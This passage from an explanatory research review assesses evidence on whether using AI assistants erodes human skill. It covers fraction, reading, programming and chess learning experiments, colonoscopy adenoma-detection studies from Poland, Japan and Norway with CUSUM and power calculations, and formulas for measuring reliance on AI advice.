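The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect because of how the researchers excluded people. To remove those who could not do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, as well as anyone who failed an attention check. But an AI user who knew nothing about fractions could get three problems right by copying the AI's answers. The researchers excluded 43 of 163 controls but only 6 of 191 AI users, so more of the weaker participants remained in the AI group.

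A rough calculation suggests that, under reasonable assumptions, the exclusions could account for most of the 17-point gap. If the AI group contained the same share of people who should have been excluded, about 44 of them stayed in. If those 44 solved 20% of the final problems, which is a guess, the other AI users would have solved about 69%, and the gap would shrink to 5 points.

Liu and colleagues designed a second experiment, with 667 people, to avoid this problem. Everyone first solved three easy problems without help, and the researchers used these and an attention check to decide whom to exclude. This time they excluded similar shares of both groups, 11.7% of AI users and 12.9% of controls. They also gave controls a sidebar of worked solutions the controls had already seen, and removed it when they removed the AI, so that both groups lost something from the screen. AI users then solved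 71% of the final problems and controls 77%. AI users skipped 10% and controls 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The six-point gap is the more credible estimate for fractions. Disruption could still explain part of it, because losing three worked examples is a much smaller change than losing an assistant that will answer everything. In both fraction experiments, one of the three final problems was an exact repeat of a practice problem. Controls had worked through it by hand, so part of their advantage may come from remembering it better rather than from being better at fractions.

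In the third experiment, 201 people answered five practice questions and three test questions about short texts. AI users got 76% of the test questions right and controls 89%. AI users skipped 8% and controls 1%, where any answer given within five seconds counted as a skip. The result suggests that the effect is not specific to arithmetic, although the sample was smaller.

Liu and colleagues go too far in interpreting skipping as a measure of persistence that is "independent of ability", since people who have practised less have more reason to skip a hard problem. The skip rates do put a rough limit on how much of the gap in correct answers comes from people openly giving up. In each experiment, the AI users' additional skips equal about half of the gap, so even if they would have solved all of those problems, the other half would remain. But participants could also rush or guess instead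 of skipping, and with fixed pay they had little reason not to. An experiment that paid some participants for accuracy could separate lower effort from lower skill.

*Designing Against Deskilling* used the same kind of task and found a smaller difference. After ten practice problems, people with an AI assistant and no further intervention solved 62% of the unaided test problems, compared with 65% for people who had practised without AI. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is consistent with the six-point loss in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. The reported averages imply a 95% confidence interval from about 11 points worse to 5 points better, and a six-point loss lies well inside that range.

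The assistants also behaved differently. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, the assistant offered guidance by default and gave the complete answer only to people who asked for it. Fewer than 40% of participants in that group asked. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of AI users said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. Participants in *Designing Against Deskilling* also knew beforehand that they would take a test without AI.

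Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they could not tell whether the effect lasts even a few hours. Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as Cognitive Crutch*, gave students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a topic with or without ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues cite this trial as evidence of a lasting loss.

### Learning new material with AI

Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 mostly junior developers who had used Python at least weekly for over a year. None knew Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with it, and a randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could write the code. On a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67% (about 65% in Anthropic's published chart). The AI group finished building about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

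The gap was largest for questions about finding errors. Developers without AI made more errors during the task and had to fix them, and the researchers suspect that this is how they learnt. The instructions may also have contributed to the gap, because although everyone knew that a quiz would follow, the researchers encouraged them to work as fast as possible, which gave developers with AI a good reason to let it write the code.

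A randomised experiment in Turkish high schools found a similar result with a more realistic task, school mathematics. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised. According to Contractor and Reyes, these students solved more practice problems but scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on a later exam without AI. A version that gave teacher-written hints instead of solutions did less harm. *Designing Against Deskilling* adds that the students with unrestricted access did not notice that they had fallen behind.

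In Contractor and Reyes's own experiment, with 211 undergraduates, the AI group by contrast led by 6.7 percentage points at first and by 5.1 a week later. All students had 35 minutes and used nearly all of it, but those with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. They most often asked ChatGPT to explain concepts, whereas the developers in Shen and Tamkin's study could get finished code for a task they had to complete quickly.

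This pattern may extend beyond these two studies. Contractor and Reyes compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments and calculated an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. The losses often came from settings where the AI could do the practice for learners, and the gains often came from settings where it coached them. The experiments also differed in subject, age group and test, so this comparison cannot prove that coaching caused the better results. It does rule out a general claim that people who learn with AI end up knowing less.

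In the longest experiment here, which lasted 12 weeks, Poulidis and colleagues (2025) trained 216 chess-club members who already had at least a year of training (Glessmer, 2026, *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*). According to one of the researchers in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, everyone received automatic AI tips at key moments, and a randomly chosen group could also ask for help whenever they wanted. Those who could ask for help improved by 30%, while the others improved by 64%.

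Both groups had AI, so the experiment shows that one form of access was worse than another, but not whether either group would have improved more without AI. Players with the button completed 24% fewer training games, so part of the difference may come from the amount of practice. Their requests for help also rose from about 5 per game in the first week to 11 in the last, even though they knew they were relying on it too much.

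The table lists the estimated effects of AI on unaided scores in standard deviations, which allows a rough comparison between tests. A negative value means people who had used AI did worse. The intervals for Shen and Tamkin, *Designing Against Deskilling*, and Contractor and Reyes were calculated from their published figures. The calculation for Shen and Tamkin assumes two groups of equal size.

| Experiment | When people took the unaided test | Effect | 95% interval |
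|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, first experiment | Immediately | −0.45 | −0.69 to −0.22 |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, second experiment | Immediately | −0.20 | −0.36 to −0.03 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | Immediately | −0.42 | −0.73 to −0.11 |
| *Designing Against Deskilling*, AI without intervention | Immediately | −0.09 | −0.32 to +0.14 |
| Shen and Tamkin, programming | Immediately | −0.74 | about −1.3 to −0.2 |
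| Bastani and colleagues, school mathematics | Later exam | −0.19 | not quoted by Contractor and Reyes |
| Contractor and Reyes, knowledge test | Immediately | +0.27 | +0.02 to +0.51 |
| Contractor and Reyes, knowledge test | One week later | +0.27 | +0.03 to +0.50 |

The table omits the chess result because INSEAD Knowledge reports only percentage improvements, without an interval, and because the comparison group also had AI. Shen and Tamkin's estimate is large, but its interval is so wide that the true effect could be no bigger than the one in Liu and colleagues' second experiment.

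### Whether people ask for answers or for help

Liu and colleagues asked the AI users in their second experiment how they had used the assistant. Those who mainly got direct answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the controls at 77%. The researchers warn that these findings are "not necessarily causal", because participants chose how to use the AI, so getting direct answers may not be what lowered the first group's score.

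The 12% who said they had not used the AI at all show why the warning matters. They solved 89% of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than the controls, although both groups had practised without AI. People who ignore a free source of answers are probably more capable or more motivated than average. The groups had similar pretest scores, but the pretest had only three easy problems and could have missed such differences.

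Participants who got direct answers also scored 11 percentage points lower on the final test than on their own pretest. This drop can't be read as 11 points of lost skill, because two of the three final problems needed more than one step, while all the pretest problems needed only one. Comparing these participants with the controls, whose score rose by one point between the same two tests, is more informative.

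Shen and Tamkin saw similar differences among their developers. Four people who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39% on the quiz, while two who let it write the code and then asked it questions about that code averaged 86%. The groups were so small that these scores are only a reason to investigate further.

Researchers can get better evidence by changing how people use the AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) did this by varying the points deducted for using it. The 124 people included in the analysis arranged six objects according to a set of clues, first without AI, then for 20 minutes with or without access to it, and finally without it again. They earned money for correct solutions. Each request for help revealed the position of one object and reduced their score by 0.1 or 0.18 of a point, depending on the group.

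All three groups got better at the puzzles. The number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. This order is consistent with easy help reducing learning, but the evidence is weak, because the difference between cheap help and no AI was significant only on a lenient test (one-sided, at the 10% level). At the end, the three groups were about equally accurate, but people who had received cheap help were slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 in the group without AI.

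Wu and colleagues also measured the share of time people spent working on a puzzle before asking for help. Those who worked alone for longer improved more, after adjusting for initial ability, but the number of requests had no detectable relationship with improvement. This suggests that someone who thinks before asking may learn more than someone who asks immediately, even if both ask equally often. This is again an association, because the researchers assigned the price of help but not the time people spent thinking. More persistent people may both think longer and learn faster.

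*Designing Against Deskilling* tested the effect of showing some participants a short message after each practice problem. The message described how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their own practice. The messages roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a complete answer, and raised the odds of solving an unaided test problem by an estimated 51%. The second result is promising but not settled. It passed the one-sided test that the researchers had planned, but the two-sided 95% interval runs from a 2% reduction in the odds to a 133% increase.

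Other participants earned fewer points when they requested more help. They used the assistant less often but showed no sign of doing better on the unaided test, averaging 58% compared with 62% for people who had the AI without either intervention. An organisation that just tells staff to use AI less may therefore reduce usage without improving their skills. Changing what people ask for looks more useful, although the evidence comes from a single session of fraction problems.

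### Applying the results to months of professional work

Most of these experiments measure how much learning people miss by using AI. Shen and Tamkin's developers had no knowledge of Trio to lose, and Contractor and Reyes chose topics that students knew little about. The chess players and the puzzle-solvers improved in every group. In these cases, a lower score after using AI means that people gained less than they could have. The results are therefore most relevant to never-skilling and to how organisations train new staff.

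The fraction and reading experiments come a little closer to measuring loss of skill, because adults had already learnt both at school. But the controls had just practised by hand, which may have improved their scores. Suppose a third group had spent the ten minutes on something unrelated and then solved 71% of the problems, the same as the AI users. The AI users would then have missed useful practice but lost no skill. For this reason, Trattner's proposed design includes a group that does not practise. Liu and colleagues had no such group, so their results cannot distinguish lost skill from missed practice.

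The accounting firm can infer very little about its experienced advisers from the size of the effects. Someone who has prepared tax returns for fifteen years will not lose that skill in a quarter of an hour, and the firm cannot estimate a year's loss by multiplying a six-point difference by the number of working days. The loss over a year could be smaller than in the experiments, because well-practised skills may fade slowly and advisers who review AI drafts still think about tax. Unlike anonymous participants on fixed pay, they also have clients and a professional reputation to protect.

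There are also reasons to expect a larger loss. Strömberg and colleagues found a fall in entrance-exam scores that took about two years to appear in full, so a short experiment could miss most of such an effect. Laboratory studies also tend to fix the time people spend on a task. At work, people may use AI to finish sooner and then do something else, which reduces their practice further. Contractor and Reyes make this point about their own positive result, which measures learning from a fixed amount of study time. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the effects they found would build up or fade with daily use.

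The experiments so far provide good evidence that practising with AI can lower unaided performance soon afterwards, and equally good evidence that it doesn't have to. This justifies care with trainees, such as having them attempt a problem before they see the AI's answer, but it isn't enough to conclude that experienced staff are losing skills. Observational studies of doctors who have used AI for months involve more suitable participants and a more realistic period of use, but they lack random assignment.

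A convincing experiment on deskilling would need to take professionals who have shown in a baseline test that they can do the work, then randomly assign some to use AI normally for many months and the rest to continue without it. At the accounting firm, about 40 advisers would prepare returns without the AI for a year while 40 colleagues used it.

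## Unaided performance at work: the colonoscopy studies

Colonoscopy is where researchers have come closest to tracking professionals' unaided skill through months of AI use. A doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the patient's large bowel and inspects the lining while pulling the camera back out. Some hospitals now use AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen during the procedure. When the software is off, the doctor has to spot growths alone, so these procedures also test unaided skill.

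### What the adenoma detection rate measures

Adenomas are growths that can turn into bowel cancer, and removing them during the colonoscopy prevents some cancers. The usual measure of how well an endoscopist finds them is the adenoma detection rate (ADR):

ADR = colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma / all colonoscopies

An endoscopist who finds adenomas in 28 of 100 patients has an adenoma detection rate (ADR) of 28%. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a September 2026 review, reports that a higher ADR is associated with fewer cancers and deaths in the years after a colonoscopy. It also notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces cancers or deaths, and that many of the extra adenomas found with AI are tiny. A fall in unaided ADR is therefore a bad sign for patients, but nobody can convert it directly into a number of cancers.

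The ADR suits repeated measurement because it comes from doctors' ordinary work, with no separate test that they could decline. Each patient's result is a yes or no, and whether a find counts depends on a laboratory's examination of the removed tissue, not on the doctor's opinion.

The ADR's main weakness is that nobody knows how many adenomas the doctor missed, so the rate depends on the patients as well as the doctor. In the Polish data described below, doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. If the share of older patients fell from 60% to 50%, the ADR would drop from about 27% to 25% with no change in skill. A doctor who finds one of a patient's four adenomas also gets the same credit as one who finds all four, so researchers often report the number of adenomas per colonoscopy as well.

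### The Polish study

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% that Sánchez cites comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres introduced AI in November and December 2021 for a trial in which the examination date determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced AI with those from the three months after, when the same doctors were using AI on other days. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction. The 19 endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

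Before AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for the patients' sex, age group and reason for the examination, Budzyń and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so an ADR of 28.4% means odds of about 0.40. Multiplying those odds by 0.69 gives about 0.27, or an ADR of about 21.5%.

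Detection fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved. But the five women among the doctors account for roughly two-thirds of the overall drop. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, and the men's change could be due to chance. There is no obvious reason why sex should matter, but a result that depends so much on five doctors is fragile. The interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points was calculated as if all 1,443 procedures were independent, so it understates the uncertainty if some doctors change much more than others.

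The centres had used AI for at most 15 weeks by the end of the study, and doctors with decades of practice are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in that time. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was marking polyps. That experiment shows how people look while the AI is on, so it is only indirect evidence about how they work without it.

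In their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a different interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and give their attention to something else, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong.

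### Criticisms of the Polish study

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and the patients changed between the two periods. Their median age dropped from 62 to 59, which would lower the ADR, and the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise it. The researchers adjusted for both, but treated age only as under 60 or 60 and over. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, expects that some bias remains. Zhou also notes that the paper leaves unclear whether the trial had randomly assigned all the later patients to colonoscopy without AI.

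A bigger disruption came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Patients from further down a waiting list may differ from earlier ones in ways that age and sex do not capture.

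The detection rate with AI makes it more plausible that the patients changed. On days when the AI was on, the ADR was 25.3%, three points below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%, so one would expect the rate with AI to exceed 28.4% if the Polish patients had stayed the same. Patients with fewer adenomas would lower detection both with and without AI, but doctors who had become less attentive might do so too.

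Budzyń and colleagues also suggest, based on the same figures, that randomised trials may make AI look better than it is, because the doctors in the control groups have already become worse at working without it. Zhou points out that supporting this would require checking, in each trial, whether those doctors had used AI before.

The paper also lacks withdrawal times, meaning how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back. Slower inspection tends to find more, so without these times nobody can tell whether the doctors spent less time looking or looked for just as long and saw less. *Is painless colonoscopy associated with trainee learning?*, a study of 1,769 procedures, found that trainees' adenoma detection fell as they gained experience, so detection can evidently change for reasons other than AI. The study suggests, but could not test, that trainees inspected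 less thoroughly as they got faster.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, report another criticism, that neither adenomas per colonoscopy nor advanced adenomas fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because adenomas per colonoscopy did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43. That 20% drop is almost the same proportion as the drop in ADR, but the count varies more between patients, so the fall is harder to distinguish from chance. Advanced adenomas stayed level, at 0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy, but the confidence interval allows for a change of about half in either direction.

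Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Mori replied to several letters, including the one from van de Sande and colleagues. They acknowledged that their study was designed to generate hypotheses and could not provide definitive conclusions. They called for trials that pay careful attention to the control conditions and to how skills change over time regardless of AI use.

### The Japanese study and the CUSUM chart

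Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at one Japanese hospital from January 2021 to December 2023. There were 53 endoscopists, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). The hospital installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, and doctors worked both with and without it throughout. The researchers matched patients from rooms with and without AI on age, sex, bowel preparation and the reason for the examination, which left 4,712 patients, half of them examined without AI. Detection without AI did not decline over the three years.

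The researchers tracked performance with a cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM. The chart shows a running score that rises after each failure and falls after each success, so a small but persistent change builds up until it becomes visible. Organisations outside medicine can also use it to follow one person's performance as results arrive.

In a common version, the organisation first chooses an acceptable detection rate *a* and an unacceptable rate *u*. After each colonoscopy it updates the score *S*:

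- If the doctor found no adenoma, add 1 − *s*.
- If the doctor found one, subtract *s*.

The weight *s* comes from the two rates:

*s* = ln(*a*/*u*) / [ln(*a*/*u*) + ln((1 − *u*)/(1 − *a*))]

With *a* = 30% and *u* = 20%, *s* is about 0.75. A colonoscopy that finds no adenoma adds 0.25 to the score, and one that finds an adenoma subtracts 0.75. The score stays roughly level at a detection rate of 25% and climbs at lower rates. The chart has two decision lines, at +*h* and −*h*. For a 5% risk of error in each direction, *h* is ln(19) divided by the same bracket as above, or about 5.5. A score above +5.5 indicates unacceptable performance, and one below −5.5 indicates acceptable performance. Between the lines, there is not yet enough evidence to decide.

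Here is an invented endoscopist who starts using AI on some days after her second block of 50 unaided colonoscopies:

| Block of 50 unaided colonoscopies | With an adenoma | Change in score | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 14 | −1.5 | −4.0 |
| 3 | 10 | +2.5 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 9 | +3.5 | +2.0 |
| 5 | 8 | +4.5 | +6.5 |

Her score crosses the upper line in the fifth block. The alarm comes late because good results in the first two blocks had taken her score four points below zero. For continuous monitoring, organisations therefore usually reset the score to zero whenever it would go negative. With a reset at the end of each block, she would begin the third block at zero and reach 6.0 by the end of the fourth. But a chart with resets will eventually raise a false alarm about anyone. An alarm should lead to a closer look at the doctor's recent patients and working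 conditions before anybody concludes that she has lost skill.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) praises the CUSUM method as independent of sample size. The method doesn't require a number of procedures fixed in advance, but it still needs data. In this example, the chart for an endoscopist whose true rate is 20% will take about 100 colonoscopies on average to cross the upper line. If the two rates were 28% and 22%, close to the Polish figures, it would take about 280. The Polish endoscopists averaged 34 unaided colonoscopies each after AI arrived, and Budzyń and colleagues rightly warned against drawing conclusions about individuals.

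In *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection*, an earlier conference abstract on the Japanese study, Misawa, Kudo and colleagues (2025) scored unaided colonoscopies in blocks of 50. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced crossed the chart's line for acceptable performance. Those who had started below 25% stayed between the chart's two lines. The researchers interpret this as no change, but a score between the lines is inconclusive.

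The study could also have missed a loss of skill, because doctors can improve through ordinary experience over three years and there was no comparison group working without AI. If the doctors would have improved by four points anyway and AI use reduced that gain by three, their detection would still have risen. The editorial mentions further limits: the study covered a single hospital, it included no beginners, and some of its authors had developed the AI system.

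Matching also left some differences between the two groups of patients. Doctors found invasive cancer in 31 patients in the rooms without AI and in 16 in the rooms with it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team attributed this mainly to patient differences they had not measured, since cancers of that size are hard to miss with or without AI. They stood by their finding that performance had not declined, but agreed that readers should interpret it cautiously.

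### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) measured endoscopists' performance before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies across these three phases. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies each before the trial, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, because Norway's national register records this without waiting for laboratory results.

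| Group | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, and neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues concluded that the doctors had neither gained nor lost skill.

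Almost all of the rise from 31.9% to 36.3% among the less experienced doctors came from a change in how the colonoscopies were divided among them, rather than from learning. Three of the seven, all with below-average rates, did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase. If every doctor had kept their own rate from the first phase, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%. The odds ratio of 1.03 is so close to 1 because it adjusts for differences between doctors.

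#### What the null result leaves open

A result that is not statistically significant may mean that nothing changed or that the study was too small to detect a change. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76, which corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, to 1.12, which corresponds to a rise to about 31%. The Norwegian trial is therefore compatible with a loss of five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The Norwegian odds ratio of 0.93 and the Polish one of 0.69 do not clearly conflict. If the true effects were equal, two studies of this size would differ by at least that much about 7% of the time.

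Sample size explains much of this uncertainty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from rate *p*₁ to rate *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

procedures in each phase. Pedersen and colleagues planned to detect a rise from 30% to 35%, which takes about 1,370 per phase by this formula. Their target was 688 per phase in each experience group, so they would reach the required number only by pooling both groups. Within one group of that size, the chance of detecting a five-point change is about 50%.

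The number needed grows quickly as the change gets smaller:

| Fall in detection rate | Procedures needed in each phase |
|---|---|
| From 30% to 20% | 290 |
| From 30% to 25% | 1,250 |
| From 30% to 27% | 3,550 |

The experienced group did more than 1,000 colonoscopies in each phase, which gave the trial about a 75% chance of detecting a five-point fall. The less experienced group did 678 in the first phase and 476 in the last, which gave about a 45% chance. These estimates treat procedures as independent. If doctors respond differently to AI, adding doctors raises the chance of detecting a fall more than adding procedures by the same doctors.

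A hospital that wants to show that its doctors have kept their skills should decide in advance the smallest loss it would act on, and then check whether the confidence interval excludes a loss of that size. Suppose that loss is a fall from 28% to 25%. The Norwegian trial's main result was "no significant change", but its confidence interval includes such a fall, so the trial does not rule it out.

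Pedersen and colleagues nevertheless argue that their results count against the idea that AI erodes skill, at least among less experienced doctors. The evidence for this group is particularly weak. The interval for the change in their performance runs from a loss of about five points to a gain of about seven. These doctors were also still learning, with an average of 17 months between their first-phase and last-phase colonoscopies. They might have improved more over that time without AI, but the trial had no group that could show this. Their mix of patients also changed. Patients with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom doctors found polyps less often, accounted for 26% of examinations in the first phase and 15% in the last.

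The researchers also looked at each doctor's detection rate. It fell for three experienced doctors and rose for three, while among the less experienced it fell for three, stayed level for two and rose for two. Each doctor did so few procedures that chance alone would produce roughly this pattern, and the results would look much the same if every doctor's true rate had fallen by two points.

### Comparing the three studies

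| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | At least one adenoma | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 53, no beginners | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| AI system | ENDO-AID | EndoBRAIN-EYE | GI Genius |
| Use of AI | Up to 15 weeks, on some days | Up to three years, in some rooms | About 70 to 310 colonoscopies per doctor |
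| Time of unaided work | While using AI on other days | While using AI in other rooms | After the AI was gone |
| Unaided detection | Fell by 6 points | No decline | No significant change |

The difference between the measures could hide a decline in doctors' ability to find tiny adenomas, because the Norwegian one excludes growths under 5 mm. AI mostly helps doctors find small growths, and a less attentive doctor would probably miss these first. Larger polyps matter more to patients, though. The Norwegian measure also depends on the doctors' own estimates of size, which vary.

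Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so a habit of waiting for the software may have carried over to the colonoscopies they did without it. That habit could fade once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors averaged about 170 colonoscopies each in the last phase, so a brief dip at the start could have gone unnoticed. But the Japanese doctors were also switching between working with and without AI, and their detection did not decline, so a carry-over effect alone cannot explain the difference between the Polish and Japanese results.

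The studies make it unlikely that AI use causes a large, lasting loss of detection skill in every group of endoscopists. They do not rule out a loss of a few points, or a larger loss among some doctors or under some working arrangements. None assigned doctors at random to work with or without AI, and the only study that found a decline was also the one in which a national screening programme stopped halfway through the study period. Mori was an author of the Polish and Norwegian papers and of the Japanese conference abstract, so the three teams overlap. He told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm deskilling, but that people who use AI tools should still be aware of the risk.

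A hospital can improve on this evidence with its own records. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI as separate indicators and scheduling regular periods of work with the AI off. Those periods would provide both practice and measurements. If the hospital also records withdrawal times and each patient's age, it can address two of the main criticisms of the Polish study.

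### Evidence from other tasks and professions

There is little direct evidence from professionals at work outside polyp detection, though aviation has a longer record on pilots' manual skills. Of the nine main studies Sánchez appraised in the 2026 review of AI in diagnosis, only the Polish study measured retained skill.

In *Upskilling of optical diagnosis performance over time with computer assisted diagnosis use*, Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues (2026) studied a different skill in Montreal, judging a polyp's type from its appearance. They checked doctors' judgments against laboratory results for 2,855 polyps between January 2021 and July 2025. The doctors' odds of being right rose by 3.4% a month when they used AI and by 1.1% a month when they didn't. The interval for the change without AI ran from a 0.3% fall to a 2.5% rise.

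The Montreal team interprets the faster improvement with AI as a sign that the software may teach doctors. But better software, or doctors learning when to follow it, would produce the same pattern, and the unaided judgments showed no clear gain. They also showed no clear loss, which is mildly reassuring, but 12 of the 30 endoscopists never used the AI, so the unaided figures do not isolate the doctors who might have lost skill.

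Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared the later independent work of new endoscopists who had trained with AI and those who had trained conventionally. Those who had trained with AI did better, which is the opposite of never-skilling. The study included only six endoscopists, so one or two talented people could account for the difference.

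In radiology, *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* avoids the problem of changing patients by using repeated readings of the same 980 chest scans. One of three senior radiologists had read each scan in ordinary practice before their hospital introduced AI, and the study measures detection again after the AI has gone. The number of nodules therefore stays constant, which is impossible in a colonoscopy study. Three radiologists are too few to represent the profession, but a hospital with an archive of old scans could copy the method with more readers. For ultrasound, the October 2026 review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* found no direct evidence of deskilling and lists measuring it as a research priority.

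## Agreement with correct and with incorrect AI output

Tests of unaided skill don't show how people decide with the AI's answer in front of them, which is how they spend most of their working day. To measure reliance in that situation, researchers have to know both whether the AI was right in each case and what the person would have decided without it.

### The two-step protocol

Researchers usually ask for two decisions so that they can see what a person would have decided without the AI. The person studies a case and records a decision, then sees the AI's answer and keeps or changes the decision. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) used this method with 249 people who solved multiple-choice logic problems. The researchers set the AI to answer four of every six problems correctly.

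An insurance assessor who pays a claim that the AI recommended paying may have followed the AI or reached the same conclusion herself, so a single decision doesn't show whether she relied on it. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, argue that researchers can't tell the two cases apart without knowing how people decide before they see the advice.

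The first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Here is how an invented assessor handles 100 claims, each of which she must either pay or refuse:

| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5 |
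| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 |

Her first decisions are right on 70 claims and the AI is right on 80. Only the AI is right on 20 claims, and only she is right on 10. Each claim has just two possible answers, so she and the AI agree whenever both are wrong, and they initially disagree only on these 30 claims.

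### The formulas

Schemmer and colleagues introduced RAIR and RSR in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). He, Kuiper and Gadiraju use both, along with several of the simpler measures below.

| Measure | Formula | Assessor's result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final decisions that match the AI / all decisions | 91/100 = 91% |
| Switch fraction | decisions switched to the AI's answer / initial disagreements | 21/30 = 70% |
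| Over-reliance | wrong advice followed / all wrong advice | 16/20 = 80% |
| Under-reliance | correct advice rejected / all correct advice | 5/80 = 6.25% |
| RAIR | switches to the right answer / cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right | 15/20 = 0.75 |
| RSR | right answers kept / cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| Accuracy under initial disagreement | right final decisions after initial disagreement / initial disagreements | 19/30 = 63% |
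| Final accuracy | right final decisions / all decisions | 79/100 = 79% |

The assessor switched from a wrong answer to a right one on 15 claims and from a right answer to a wrong one on 6, which raised her accuracy from 70% to 79%. Copying the AI every time would have given her 80%. She accepted good advice three times out of four, but when she was right and the AI was wrong, she gave up her answer more than half the time.

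Published figures can have different denominators, so anyone comparing them has to check. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines over-reliance as the number of correct first decisions that people changed to wrong ones because of the AI, divided by the number of all initial disagreements. By that formula, the assessor's over-reliance is 6/30, or 20%, instead of 80%. The review's appendix also prints the formula for RSR with the same numerator and denominator, so it would always equal 1.

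With more than two possible answers, the person and the AI can both be wrong and still disagree. Such cases enter the switch fraction and accuracy under initial disagreement, but not RAIR or RSR. For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

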